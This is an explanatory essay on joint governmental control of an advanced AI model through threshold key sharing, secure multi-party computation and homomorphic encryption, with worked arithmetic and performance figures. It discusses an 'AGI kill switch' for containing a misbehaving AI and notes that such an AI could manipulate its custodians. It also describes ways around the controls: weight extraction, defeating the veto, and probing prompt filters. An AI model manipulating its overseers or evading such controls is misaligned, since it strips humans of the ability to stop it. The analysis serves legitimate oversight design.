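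The ceremony worked, and IANA broadcast it live. But the operator's own employees held the outsiders' credentials, although the rules exclude such employees from that role. The quorum was met only formally, and the real safeguards were the broadcast, the auditors and the consent of the absent officers. In an emergency, nine governments might similarly leave their shares with embassy staff in the host state. This would keep the model available, but the host could then seize all the shares in one city.

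IANA also reduced how often it needed a quorum. It usually holds four ceremonies a year, each covering three months, according to its *Key Signing Ceremonies*. In April 2020, participants signed keys for three quarters at once, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41*. Olaf Kolkman, one of the officers, told TechTarget that quarterly signing is meant to limit how long a stolen key stays useful, so signing further ahead lengthened that period. Governments that approved nine months of use in advance would face a similar trade-off. They would protect the service against a missed meeting, but they could not stop its use during those nine months by refusing to renew approval.

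### Changing the holders

A model project would also have to change its share-holders. Forethought describes its draft treaty as an interim arrangement, which members must replace within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. Before then, a founder might leave, or a spy might obtain a founder's share. Refreshing only replaces the shares within the same group, while resharing can move the secret to different holders under a different threshold, without anyone reconstructing it.

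Each participating old holder treats its own share as a new secret and divides it among the new group. Suppose holders 1, 2 and 3 from the earlier example, with shares 64, 96 and 41, want to transfer the secret to four new holders, any two of whom can recover it. They choose the lines 64 + 10x, 96 + 4x and 41 + 15x. The first new holder receives the values at x = 1, which are 74, 3 and 56 modulo 97, and combines them with the old multipliers 3, −3 and 1 to get 75. The other three get 11, 44 and 77 in the same way. All four numbers lie on the line 42 + 33x modulo 97, so any two holders can recover 42. The first two compute 2 × 75 − 11 = 139, which is 42 modulo 97.

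When membership changes, the states must decide again what the threshold should be. If a tenth state joined and the threshold stayed at six, blocking would take five states instead of four. Keeping the two-thirds rule would require raising the threshold to seven. If a founder left and destroyed its share, six-of-nine would become six-of-eight, and any three of the remaining states could block.

Lost shares have the same effect. If each holder is 95% reliable, a six-of-nine scheme succeeds 99.4% of the time with one share lost, 95.6% with two lost, and 73.5% with three lost, because all six remaining holders must then agree. IANA requires its recovery share-holders to prove once a year that they still have their shares. A treaty could adopt the same check, and any six founders who still had their shares could use resharing to replace a missing one.

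By resharing, any six founders can admit a newcomer, exclude the other three or lower the threshold to two. This gives them no new access to existing models, since any six could already decrypt those. But if they lowered the threshold and the developer kept encrypting new models with the same public key, two states might be able to open a model that the original rule would have protected. The developer should therefore use a public key only while all the founders accept the current distribution of shares.

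As with refreshing, the old shares keep working until their holders destroy them. At least four of the nine original holders must destroy their shares to leave fewer than the six needed, and none of them can prove that it has done so. A departing state can safely keep its share only if fewer than five other holders can still supply theirs.

IANA handles succession by passing on a physical card. A retiring share-holder hands over a smartcard in a tamper-evident bag, staff check the bag's serial number, and the successor gets the same share. If a card comes back without good evidence that it is untampered, IANA treats the share as compromised. Issuing a new set of shares requires all seven holders to attend, while rebuilding the master key requires five. Governments could use similar cards, but the cards would have to make copying difficult from the moment the shares were stored on them.

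The project could instead replace the key itself, as ICANN has just done for the root zone. ICANN published the new root key in January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS, the change went as planned, although some systems reportedly had problems, and ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. ICANN had planned to change the key every three years, but the previous change was in 2018. It attributes the delay to the pandemic and a hardware upgrade.

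Revocation works for a signing key because computers around the world can be updated to reject its signatures, but a decryption key has no equivalent. If the founders encrypt the weights again under a new key, the old key still opens the old encrypted file, and each founder may have kept a copy of that file. They would have to destroy either every copy of it or enough shares of the old key that the remaining shares could not reconstruct the key.

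## Running the model on secret shares

Once six governments have decrypted the weights, replacing a key can't take them back. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) avoids this problem because the founders run the model on shares of the weights and never decrypt them.

To query the model, a user splits the question into shares and sends one to each founder's machine. The machines work through the model's layers and send back shares of the answer, which the user combines. No machine has access to the weights, the question, the answer or any intermediate result. If too many machines disconnect, the calculation stops.

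### Shares and sums

Most large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets every word fragment use information from the others, and a feed-forward network then processes each fragment separately. Most of the work is multiplying numbers by weights and adding the results. BERT-base, a small model that researchers often use to test private inference, has 12 layers and represents each fragment as 768 numbers. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives dimensions that imply about 7.1 million weights in the main matrices of each layer, and every fragment needs one multiplication for each of those weights.

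Two parties, A and B, can share a number by splitting it into two random parts that add up to it, like the two-part key in the Five Eyes example. To share 7 modulo 97, A could hold 30 and B 74.

The parties can add shared numbers without exchanging any messages. If they also hold 51 and 52 as shares of 6, A adds 30 and 51 to get 81, and B adds 74 and 52 to get 126, or 29 modulo 97. These new shares add up to 110, or 13 modulo 97, which is the sum of 7 and 6. The parties can also multiply a shared number by one they all know without exchanging messages, since each party multiplies its own share.

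### Multiplying two secrets

A layer first multiplies its input by three weight matrices to produce three sets of numbers called queries, keys and values. The input and the matrices are both secret. If A and B each multiplied only their own shares, the result would leave out the products of A's shares with B's, which neither party can calculate alone.

The usual solution is a Beaver triple, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver. Before the query arrives, the parties obtain shares of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product, *c*. They use *a* and *b* to disguise the numbers they want to multiply. Suppose *x* = 7 is a weight, *y* = 6 is an input, and the triple is 11, 20 and 26 (since 11 × 20 = 220, which is 26 modulo 97).

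| Value | A's share | B's share | Together (modulo 97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 30 | 74 | 7 |
| y | 51 | 52 | 6 |
| a | 64 | 44 | 11 |
| b | 88 | 29 | 20 |
| c | 15 | 11 | 26 |
| x − a | −34 | 30 | −4 (opened) |
| y − b | −37 | 23 | −14 (opened) |
| xy | 84 | 55 | 42 |

Each party subtracts its share of *a* from its share of *x*, and its share of *b* from its share of *y*. They then tell each other the results, so both learn that *x* − *a* is −4 and *y* − *b* is −14. Because *x* is *a* − 4 and *y* is *b* − 14, their product is

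xy = c − 4b − 14a + 56.

Both parties know the last term, (−4) × (−14) = 56, so only one of them adds it. A calculates 15 − 4 × 88 − 14 × 64 + 56 = −1,177, which is 84 modulo 97. B calculates 11 − 4 × 29 − 14 × 44 = −721, which is 55 modulo 97. The two shares add up to 139, or 42 modulo 97, and neither party has seen the 7, the 6 or the 42.

The opened differences reveal nothing because *a* and *b* are random. Knowing that *x* is 4 less than *a* doesn't help someone who doesn't know *a*, which could be any number from 0 to 96. But the parties must not use the same *a* to hide a different number. If they later used 11 to hide a 9, they would open −2, and both would see that the new secret was 2 larger than the old one. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) forbids such reuse for this reason, so the system uses fresh random material on every run.

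Many systems rely on a trusted dealer to make the triples, and Ma and colleagues also assume one in principle. In the nine-member project, a dealer would be dangerous because it could recover the whole model. If it knew that *a* was 11 and saw the opened −4, it would know that the weight was 7, and it could do the same for every other weight. The founders would have to make the triples jointly, using another cryptographic protocol, so that nobody knew them.

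### Keeping fractions in range

Weights are usually fractions, while the shares are whole numbers, so the parties multiply every value by a fixed scale and round the result. With a scale of 100, 1.5 becomes 150 and 0.4 becomes 40. Their product is 6,000, which stands for 0.6 at a scale of 10,000. The parties then have to divide by 100 to return to the original scale, because otherwise the numbers would soon exceed the modulus.

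The parties can't simply divide their own shares. Suppose they work modulo 100,000 and hold the 6,000 as 70,000 and 36,000. Dividing each share by 100 gives 700 and 360, which add up to 1,060 instead of 60, because the original shares added up to more than 100,000 and wrapped around. The parties need to correct for the wraparound without revealing whether it happened, since that would disclose something about the secret. Zhu and colleagues use a separate interactive protocol for this step after each multiplication of fixed-point numbers. Real systems use powers of two for the scale and usually for the modulus, but they have the same problem.

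### Softmax, activation and normalisation

The layer next multiplies queries by keys to score how relevant each fragment is to each of the others. A function called softmax turns the scores into proportions. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 67%, 24% and 9%. The layer then mixes the values in these proportions.

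The parties can add and multiply shares, but they can't take exponentials or divide, so they need approximations. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS*, a survey by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), describes a common one for exponentials. The parties subtract the largest score from every score, so that none is above zero, and set the exponential of very negative results to zero. For the rest, they replace eˣ with (1 + x/2ʳ) raised to the power 2ʳ, which takes only *r* squarings. Five squarings give 0.362 for e⁻¹, whose true value is 0.368.

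Finding the largest score takes a lot of computation. A share looks random whether the secret is large or small, so the parties need a protocol that works on the secrets' binary digits to compare them. The result of each comparison also has to stay secret, so the parties can't use it to decide which branch of the program to run, as an ordinary program would. Instead, they select the right result using a shared 0 or 1 that none of them can read.

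The feed-forward network has a similar problem with its activation function, often GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, turns large negative ones into almost zero, and follows a curve in between. Some systems approximate GELU in three pieces, which again requires comparisons. Others replace it with 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5, which needs no comparisons. That formula gives 0.5 at zero, where GELU gives 0, and substitutions this crude generally require developers to retrain the model. The developer would have to finish retraining before splitting the weights, and the nine founders would have to test the altered model, since they would be running that version.

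Each layer also normalises its numbers by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The mean is easy to compute because it requires only addition and division by a known number. To divide by the standard deviation, the parties can start with a guess *g* for 1/√*v*, where *v* is the variance, and improve it by repeatedly calculating g(3 − vg²)/2. If the variance is 4 and the first guess is 0.4, two rounds give 0.472 and 0.498, close to the correct 0.5.

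These non-linear steps took more than 85% of the running time in one MPC system that Li and colleagues cite. Some designers save time by revealing intermediate values in shuffled order, but *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) shows that this can expose the weights.

### Running with six machines out of nine

Splitting a number into a sum works for a unanimity rule, because all the shares are needed to recover it. For a six-of-nine rule, the developer would instead share each weight using Shamir's polynomials. The founders can still add shared numbers without exchanging messages, and Beaver triples still work if they are also in Shamir form. Opening a difference takes six shares, so any six machines can run the model while the other three are offline.

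A simpler way to multiply is for each holder to multiply its share of one number by its share of the other, but this doesn't work with a six-of-nine rule. The results lie on a polynomial whose constant term is the product and whose degree is double that of the original polynomials. A six-of-nine rule uses polynomials of degree five, so the resulting polynomial has degree ten, and recovering the product would take 11 holders. With a five-of-nine rule, the resulting polynomial has degree eight and nine holders are enough, though all of them must take part in the multiplication.

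Cryptographers distinguish settings with an honest majority, where more than half of the participants follow the protocol, from settings without one. Under a five-of-nine rule, the weights need protection against at most four colluding states, which is a minority. Under a six-of-nine rule, they need protection against five, so the project can't rely on an honest majority. Raising the threshold from five to six made little technical difference for a shared key, but here it rules out some of the more efficient protocols.

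### Designing for rival governments

The calculation above also assumed that A and B were semi-honest. Suppose B reports 31 instead of 30 when they open *x* − *a*. Both parties then use −3 instead of −4 and end up with shares of 48. A does not notice, and the error of 6 equals the secret *y*. A malicious state that could see how its lie changed an answer might therefore spoil the result and also learn something about the weights.

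To detect such lies, the parties can tag every shared number. They hold shares of a secret key, say 29, that none of them knows. Each number's tag is the number multiplied by the key, and it is also held in shares. The tag for 7 is 203, or 9 modulo 97. To change the 7 to an 8 undetected, B has to raise the tag by 29, and it can only guess that amount. Its chance of guessing correctly is one in 97, and real systems use much larger numbers to make it negligible.

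The basic tag check shows that somebody cheated, but not who. A hostile government could keep disrupting the service while denying responsibility, unless the others accepted the overhead of a protocol that also identifies the cheater. They could then replace the cheater's machine with one of the three not taking part.

Cryptographers also ask whether cheaters can prevent the honest parties from getting a result. Some protocols guarantee the output, while others provide only "security with abort", where a cheater can stop the computation but can't learn the secrets or make the others accept a false answer. Cohen and Lindell (2017), in *Fairness Versus Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation*, note that without an honest majority it is not always possible to guarantee the output or to guarantee fairness, which means that if one party gets its output, all the others do too.

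A veto depends on the ability to abort the computation, which most users would consider a failure. Li and colleagues describe it as a weakness of existing systems that inference can't finish if a participant refuses to send data, although the data stay private. In the nine-member project, inference should stop in this way when four founders refuse. The lack of fairness also matters less if each answer goes to only one user.

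Rival governments therefore need a protocol that protects the weights against five colluding, malicious states, has no trusted dealer, and allows an abort. Published systems rarely aim for this. Li and colleagues find that most assume semi-honest participants, and those with more than two parties often also assume an honest majority. *SecureRouter* (2026) calls the semi-honest model "standard". *Secure Inference for Vertically Partitioned Data Using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (2024) allows all but one of the participants to collude, but assumes that even the colluders follow the protocol.

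One reason is that the semi-honest model takes much less computation. *SecP-Tuning* (2025), a system for adapting language models to private data, chooses it for that reason, though it acknowledges in a footnote that the malicious model is closer to the real world. The other reason is that most researchers are solving a different problem, such as letting a hospital query a company's model without revealing patients' records to the company. In *EncFormer*, the company's server holds the weights in usable form. *FuseFSS* treats the weights as public by default and hides only the user's data, which it splits between two servers that must not collude. A company that cheats its customers risks lawsuits and lost business, so semi-honest behaviour may be a more reasonable assumption there than among the nine founders.

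Some systems protect against malicious participants but have other restrictions. Falcon and Fantastic Four, which *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) cites, assume an honest majority. *Helen* (2019) is closer to the political situation of the nine-member project, because it lets competing organisations train a model together without trusting one another, and decryption requires all of them. However, it handles only linear models, which lack the non-linear steps that make transformers so difficult.

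### Encrypting the weights under a joint key

Homomorphic encryption lets a single data centre run the whole model on encrypted numbers. The founders create a joint public key and hold shares of the private key, as in threshold decryption. The developer encrypts the weights with the public key, and the founders' machines are needed only to decrypt the answers. This method avoids most of the messages between countries but requires much heavier computation in the data centre. Martic and colleagues described this kind of control through a shared key in 2018.

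The discrete-logarithm encryption from the earlier example allows one operation on encrypted numbers, which is multiplication. With the public key 25 and the random number 2, the message 3 becomes the pair 256 and 319. With the random number 3, the message 5 becomes 206 and 325. Multiplying the first numbers together and the second numbers together, modulo 389, gives 221 and 201. When the holders decrypt this pair they get 15, although nobody has decrypted the 3 or the 5.

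That scheme can multiply but not add, while the one in *Helen* can add but can't multiply two encrypted numbers. Fully homomorphic schemes can do both, as a neural network requires. One called CKKS is popular for neural networks because it handles approximate fractions. In CKKS, every multiplication uses up one of a limited number of levels. When they run out, the computer has to restore them with a demanding procedure called bootstrapping.

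*HE-OFT* (2026), which describes a system for adapting a model to several parties' private data, uses a version of CKKS in which any *t* of the parties can decrypt but fewer cannot. The parties can also transfer a result from the joint key to one person's key without reading it, so an answer could go to a Japanese ministry without the other founders seeing it. The parties restore levels with a "collective refresh" instead of bootstrapping, and every party must contribute to it. If the nine-member project copied this method, any one founder could stop the model partway through a calculation, whatever threshold the treaty set for decryption. The data centre would have to do its own bootstrapping to preserve the six-of-nine rule. In practice, *HE-OFT* requires all the parties for decryption too, so its decryption and refresh thresholds are the same.

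Joint decryption can be very accurate, at least for small models. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which three sites fitted a model of patient survival and all three were needed to decrypt the results. The coefficients differed from those calculated without encryption by less than two parts in a trillion.

Most designers of encrypted inference encrypt the user's data but not the weights. *Fully Homomorphically Encrypted Deep Learning as a Service* (2021) explains that encrypting the weights too would slow the computation roughly tenfold and tie the network to a single key. A single key would be inconvenient for a company with many customers, but governments that want joint control need the model to depend on one.

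The host state could extract the model's weights here by submitting them for decryption a few at a time, labelled as answers. The other founders can't tell from an encrypted number whether it contains part of an answer or a weight, and if only the host's key could unlock the results, they would not see what they had released. To prevent this, they would need a mathematical proof that each result came from running the agreed model, or one of them would have to repeat the calculation on its own encrypted copy and compare the results. Under MPC, the founders' machines run the agreed program themselves, so the host can't substitute another one without their help.

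### The "AGI kill switch"

The undated forum post *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* is an informal early statement of the encrypted design. It proposes training and running an advanced AI under homomorphic encryption, so that sending it readable input or getting readable output requires *m* of *n* key shares. Custodians, whose identities would be secret, would watch the input and output. If the AI behaved badly, they would destroy enough shares to make the key unrecoverable, and the AI could no longer understand or affect the world. Under a six-of-nine rule, this would take four custodians.

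The post was about containing an AI rather than sharing one among governments, but the mechanism is nearly the same. It also uses indistinguishability obfuscation to hide the key inside a program whose workings nobody can read. Threshold decryption makes the obfuscation unnecessary. Governments would also have to give up the secrecy that protects the custodians from threats in the proposal.

Commenters on the post objected that the encryption was not the weak point. One argued that a shutdown switch for the server room, with keys for several people, would do nearly the same job. The proposer replied that a switch doesn't stop a thief from using stolen weights, whereas encrypted weights are useless without the key. That reply is stronger for governments than for the original purpose, because a host state can guard a switch with soldiers but can't seize key shares held abroad by force. Another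 commenter pointed out that the custodians have to read the AI's unencrypted output to judge it, which exposes them to manipulation. The proposer agreed, and encryption doesn't prevent this.

### What the founders could stop

Either method gives the founders a veto that lasts beyond the first release. If the other founders kept their shares at home, the United States could seize the data centres on its territory while the model was in service and get only one share of the weights under MPC, or an encrypted model under the joint key. The service would stop as soon as four of the others disconnected. This covers the case that the shared-key design leaves open, in which a government defects once the model is in use.

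The founders could stop the model temporarily by withholding their shares, or permanently by destroying them, without having to ask the operator to delete anything. But "consent to every query" means the consent of any six states, because another state can take the place of one that refuses. Germany alone could not stop an American query by keeping its own machine out of it.

Neither method deals with a copy the developer made before sharing or encrypting the weights. Training the model on shares from the start would solve this problem, but it is even harder than running the model on shares. *SecP-Tuning* notes that the backward pass adds many more of the operations that MPC handles badly.

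Six founders can also bypass the veto by pooling their shares and reconstructing the weights. They could already run the model together, but after reconstruction each could keep a copy and run it alone at full speed, and none could stop the others. The slower the protocol, the more tempting this becomes. The treaty can't prevent it by letting six states run the model while requiring nine to reconstruct it, because six machines that can run the model without the others have all the information needed to rebuild it.

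The founders cannot control answers the model has already given. Bluemke and colleagues' copy problem applies to an answer as much as to a weights file. A government that has obtained a list of weaknesses in a rival's power grid, or a working program to exploit them, keeps it after the others disconnect. It could also save large numbers of answers and use them to train a model of its own.

### Secret prompts and informed consent

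Founders might want to refuse only certain uses, such as attacks on other countries' networks, but in the basic MPC design they can't see what a user is asking. They might still know which government sent a prompt, when, and roughly how long it was, which would be enough to set a quota or cut off a government.

If the founders can read the prompts, they can refuse them selectively, but they can also see any secrets the prompts contain. Suppose Japan's defence ministry wanted to know how an enemy might get past its missile defences. The other founders would learn a good deal about the ministry's worries from the question alone, and more from any attached documents. Even close allies don't routinely share such material. The ministry would probably use a less capable model that it controlled by itself, and the joint project would receive only the queries that users didn't mind sharing.

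Giving the job to an independent inspectorate doesn't remove the conflict. A body that oversees a flow of information may know more than anyone else and could misuse what it knows, which Bluemke and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem. An inspectorate that read every founder's prompts would also be a very attractive target for spies.

They suggest using cryptography to check specific properties of information without revealing the rest. In the nine-member project, the founders' machines could run a second model on shares of the prompt and reveal only its output, "allow" or "refuse". The main model would answer only if the output was "allow", and the machines could run a similar check on the answer before the user received it. This seems the most promising compromise, although running another model on shares adds computation.

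Relying on a filter would still be a long way from informed consent. The founders would have to agree in advance on what it should refuse, and it would make mistakes that nobody could examine without reading the prompts. A government could also divide a forbidden project into questions that each looked harmless. If the founders could all inspect the filter, they could practise against it until they found wording that passed. Secret filters would be worse if each founder could supply its own. Germany, for example, could write one that refused any prompt mentioning a particular submarine, and would learn from every refusal that somebody was asking about that submarine.

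The founders could also store each prompt encrypted under their joint key and decrypt it only if six of them agreed there was good reason for suspicion. Users' secrets would be safe from any one founder, though not from six acting together. Inspectors who opened the record might discover a forbidden use, but only after the user had received the answer.

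## What secure computation costs

The founders would accept these protocols only if the model still answered in a useful time. An early figure for a model of several billion parameters came from PUMA (2023), in which Dong, Lu and colleagues ran Meta's LLaMA-7B on shares held by three servers. The paper's title gives the inference time as "five minutes". *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) uses a lower figure from PUMA, 164 seconds for each token after the first. (Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.) An unprotected model ten times as large produces a token in tens of milliseconds. PUMA's three servers exchanged 2.1 GB per token over a 20-gigabit-per-second local network. The protocol assumed that all three were semi-honest and that no two colluded.

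SIGMA (2024) cut the time per pass to 23 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model and ran a 13-billion-parameter model in 38 seconds. It uses a dealer and two servers with graphics processors (GPUs). Before the query arrives, the dealer sends each server a set of keys that let it compute its half of a comparison while exchanging little data with the other server. The keys take up 255 GB for the smaller model and 419 GB for the larger, and they can be used for only one query. The 23 and 38 seconds exclude the time needed to make and deliver the keys.

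Das and colleagues surveyed 62 systems published up to July 2026, and none has since run a larger model under the same kind of protection. CryptoMoE's model has 16.4 billion parameters but uses only about 2.8 billion for each token. FLUTE ran a model with 70 billion parameters but encrypted only part of it.

### Two servers in one laboratory

FuseFSS, the system by Ma and colleagues, replaces SIGMA's non-linear steps with faster ones. They ran both systems on the same pair of GPUs, so the comparison is fair. FuseFSS was 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast on BERT and GPT-style models, but only 1.05 to 1.22 times as fast on LLaMA models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On the 7-billion-parameter model, FuseFSS took 8.9 seconds for a pass over 64 tokens, compared with 10.9 seconds for SIGMA, and used up 134 GB of keys.

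A pass over 16 tokens still took 5.6 seconds, so most of that time doesn't depend on the length of the text. Extrapolating to one token gives four or five seconds, which is probably close to the fastest that current methods could generate the next token with a model this size.

Nine governments couldn't match those conditions, because FuseFSS relies on a dealer and two semi-honest servers, and by default its weights are public. It also assumes a much more favourable network than the governments would have. Ma and colleagues give times for a wide-area network (WAN), which normally links distant sites, but their round trip of 4 milliseconds (ms) would suit two data centres in the same region. They calculated these times with a formula rather than sending data over a real link. Even so, BERT-base, with about 110 million parameters, took 9.9 seconds on the modelled network, compared with 1.1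 seconds on the test machine.

### Encrypted queries and public models

Two other systems need no dealer. BumbleBee (2025) uses homomorphic encryption for the matrix multiplications and MPC for the rest, and takes 832 seconds per token on ordinary processors. NEXUS (2025) uses homomorphic encryption throughout, so the user sends one encrypted question and waits for the encrypted answer. It averages 52 seconds per token on four A100 GPUs, but only when it processes 32 queries together. Das and colleagues calculate that a single query would take about 28 minutes per token.

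In both systems the server holds the weights in usable form. If encrypting the weights as well causes the same tenfold slowdown in models of this size, the 28 minutes would become almost five hours.

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher speeds, but the model's weights are public, and neither of the system's two modes stops the server's owner from running the model alone. The first mode lets someone with a laptop use a large computer and check that it did the multiplications correctly. Its reported speed is 7 to 33 tokens per second on Llama 4, a model with 400 billion parameters, over a network with a 10 ms round trip, but the server reads the user's prompt. The second mode hides the prompt, but the user's machine has to exchange messages with the server for each multiplication, so Merbaum and colleagues recommend it only over very short links. They tested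 it on GPUs connected inside a data centre.

A host state could try to get weights decrypted by passing them off as answers. The proofs that would prevent this are much slower to produce. Merbaum and colleagues cite figures for FlashProve, a proof system from Anthropic, which takes 58.8 seconds on a high-end GPU to prove one token of Llama 4, plus about 21 seconds to check the proof. Those times are for unencrypted computation. Encrypted computation already takes thousands of times more work, so proving it would take much longer.

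### More parties, and dishonest ones

Most of the research covers two or three parties. In *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 to 63 semi-honest parties using packed secret sharing, a version of Shamir's scheme that hides several numbers in one polynomial. The largest model they tested was VGG16, an image classifier from 2014. With 11 parties on a simulated network with a 40 ms round trip and 100 megabits per second, one classification took 659 seconds. The same 11 parties took 38 seconds on a fast local network, so the slower network alone increased the time about 17-fold. With 63 parties the time rose to 2,082 seconds, but the team had only 11 servers, so several parties must have shared each machine.

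The parties made their own random material, as the founders would have to. Making it took 60% of the total time with 11 parties and 83% with 63. Figures from systems with a dealer usually exclude this work, so they can omit more than half of the total time.

The protection is also weaker than the founders need. In both tests, the scheme protected against only three colluding parties, because packing more numbers into each polynomial reduces the number of colluders it can withstand. With nine parties, packing two numbers at a time would protect against three colluding states, but the six-of-nine rule requires protection against five.

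*LRD-MPC* (Tang, Wang and Annavaram, 2026) uses a protocol that fits better. It splits the weights among any number of servers and keeps them secret as long as one server stays honest, so six servers could keep the weights secret even if five founders colluded. Each server does about three times as many multiplications as in ordinary inference, and every matrix multiplication needs a round of communication, plus another to rescale the result. Tang and colleagues replace each large weight matrix with the product of two smaller ones, which changes the model slightly and makes inference up to 25% faster. They too assume that everybody follows the protocol.

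Only four of the 62 systems in Das and colleagues' survey protect against malicious participants. One is Mosformer (2025), by Cheng, Xia and colleagues, which runs large transformers on three servers. The project would need the same protection with six or more servers. If every number carries a tag, the machines have to perform most operations on both the number and the tag, so a reasonable minimum is twice the work of a semi-honest system.

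| System | Model | Parties (all semi-honest except Maverick's server) | Weights | Conditions | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | 7 billion parameters | 3 | Secret-shared | Local network, 20 Gbps | 164 s per token | 2.1 GB |
| SIGMA | 7 and 13 billion | 2 and a dealer | Hidden from the user | GPUs, preparation excluded | 23 and 38 s per pass | 12 and 19 GB |
| FuseFSS | 7 billion | 2 and a dealer | Public by default | GPUs in one laboratory, preparation excluded | 8.9 s per pass (64 tokens) | – |
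| BumbleBee | 7 billion | User and server | Hidden from the user | Ordinary processors | 832 s per token | 5.6 GB |
| NEXUS | 8 billion | User and server | Hidden from the user | Four GPUs, 32 queries at once | 52 s per token | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | VGG16 | 11 | Secret-shared | 40 ms, 100 Mbps | 659 s per image | 1.7 GB per party |
| Maverick | 400 billion | User and server | Public | 10 ms, 1 Gbps, prompt visible | 0.03 to 0.14 s per token | – |

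### One comparable pair in 1,891

The time column is not a sound basis for ranking the systems. Das and colleagues compared every pair among their 62 systems (1,891 pairs) on eight points, including what the protocol keeps secret, which parties must be trusted, which kind of model it ran, how far the developers altered the model, and whether the time includes preparation. Only 395 pairs had run similar workloads, and only one pair, NEXUS and Euston (2026), matched on all eight points, because one team had deliberately reimplemented the other's system. Even so, the two papers differ on whether the total should include work on the user's own computer.

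Das and colleagues classified the papers by hand, and some of the labels are judgement calls. But when they counted every missing detail as a match, the number of comparable pairs rose only to 93, or about 5%.

The apparent sevenfold improvement from PUMA to SIGMA in one year also reflects SIGMA's use of a dealer and GPUs, and its exclusion of preparation from the total. When Ma and colleagues ran BERT with BumbleBee on their own machines, it took 290 seconds, compared with about one second for FuseFSS. They don't claim this as a speedup, because BumbleBee ran on ordinary processors and has no dealer to do part of the work in advance.

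Comparisons are more reliable when one team makes them on its own equipment, and recent ones of this kind show modest gains. FuseFSS improved on SIGMA by at most 22% on LLaMA models, two years after SIGMA appeared. Das and colleagues find that 49 of the 62 papers used better cryptography, but that it was never the only source of the reported gain. Some of the rest came from smaller models, cruder approximations or better hardware.

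Almost all of these figures also come from laboratories. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of commercial AI services and found that researchers tested defences on production services less than half as often as attacks. It also found that customers cannot on their own adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware defences against a provider. A founder that distrusted the project's operator therefore could not add this protection later without the operator's help.

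### Larger models

An AGI project's model would presumably have far more than 13 billion parameters. Das and colleagues extrapolated the running times of four systems to models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. SIGMA would take about 115 seconds per pass for the 70-billion model and 384 seconds for the 405-billion model. PUMA would take 27 minutes and 2.6 hours per token, and BumbleBee 2.3 hours and 13 hours. For the 70-billion model, NEXUS would take 7.6 minutes per token with 32 queries packed together, or about four hours per token for a single query.

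They put protected inference at 1,000 to 100,000 times slower than unprotected inference overall. They also cite a separate survey of twenty homomorphic encryption systems that found a slowdown of roughly 10,000 times.

The extrapolation is better founded for SIGMA than for the others. Das and colleagues fitted a curve to its three smaller models and predicted the time for the 13-billion-parameter model to within 8%. For systems tested on only one large model, they had to assume how the time would grow with model size. And 405 billion parameters is 31 times the largest model anyone has measured, so a machine might, for instance, run out of memory well below that size. Still, an error of a factor of two or three in either direction would hardly change what the founders could do with the model.

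If the gap halved every year, it would take ten years to close a factor of 1,000 and 17 years to close a factor of 100,000. Recent improvements on large models have been slower than that. Faster chips help less than one might expect because they also speed up the unprotected models that the founders' rivals would be using.

### Memory, traffic and single-use keys

Shares take up more space than ordinary weights. Tang and colleagues use a 64-bit number, or eight bytes, for each weight, while an unprotected model typically uses two bytes or fewer. Each founder would therefore hold 560 GB of shares for a 70-billion-parameter model and 8 TB for a model with a trillion parameters. Governments could easily store this, but their machines would also have to read all of it for every token, so each of the nine founders would need a room full of GPUs to do its part of the computation.

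Traffic is harder to deal with. Das and colleagues project 18 to 58 GB per token for the three interactive systems at 70 billion parameters. This would take 24 to 77 minutes per token at 100 megabits per second, or 14 to 46 seconds on a dedicated line of 10 gigabits per second. These projections are for two or three parties. With six machines, the protocol that Tang and colleagues use would require each machine to send its part of every opened number to the other five.

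SIGMA would also need about 1.4 TB of keys from the dealer for one query to a 70-billion-parameter model. Sending them over a 9.4-gigabit local network would take 20 minutes, ten times as long as the computation. The founders could deliver the keys in advance, even by shipping disks, because the keys don't depend on the query. But a state that wanted to use the model heavily in a crisis could do so only until its stock ran out, and a founder could quietly limit use by contributing less to the next batch.

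### An estimate for machines on different continents

Faster hardware cannot shorten the time messages spend travelling. In every round, the machines must wait for one another's messages before continuing. This delay is roughly the number of layers times the rounds per layer times the round-trip time.

Ma and colleagues' results imply about 93 communication rounds per model layer. BERT-base takes 9.94 seconds in total on their 4 ms network. Computing takes 1.02 seconds of this, and moving 0.891 GB in each direction at 400 MB per second takes another 4.46. The remaining 4.46 seconds correspond to about 1,116 round trips, or 93 for each of the model's 12 layers. The same subtraction for BERT-large, which has 24 layers, also gives 93 rounds per layer.

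A model with 80 layers, the number in Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models, would then need 7,440 rounds per token. With a round trip of 80 ms, the estimated wait is 595 seconds, almost ten minutes, for each token. This excludes the time for computation and data transfer. If a protocol needed only 30 rounds per layer, the wait would still be 192 seconds per token.

FuseFSS needs 93 rounds per layer with two semi-honest servers and a dealer, and six distrustful governments would probably need more. In Zhang and colleagues' protocols, a simple activation function takes 12 rounds. Finding the largest of 128 scores takes seven stages of pairwise comparisons, each of which halves the number of scores left and takes 12 rounds. That makes 84 rounds for one part of the softmax, almost as many as FuseFSS needs for a whole layer.

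On the other hand, the estimate assumes a full round trip for every round. If all the machines send their messages at the same time, each waits only for a one-way trip, and the delay falls to about five minutes. Protocols in which one machine collects the messages and sends back a result, such as Zhang and colleagues', need the full round trip.

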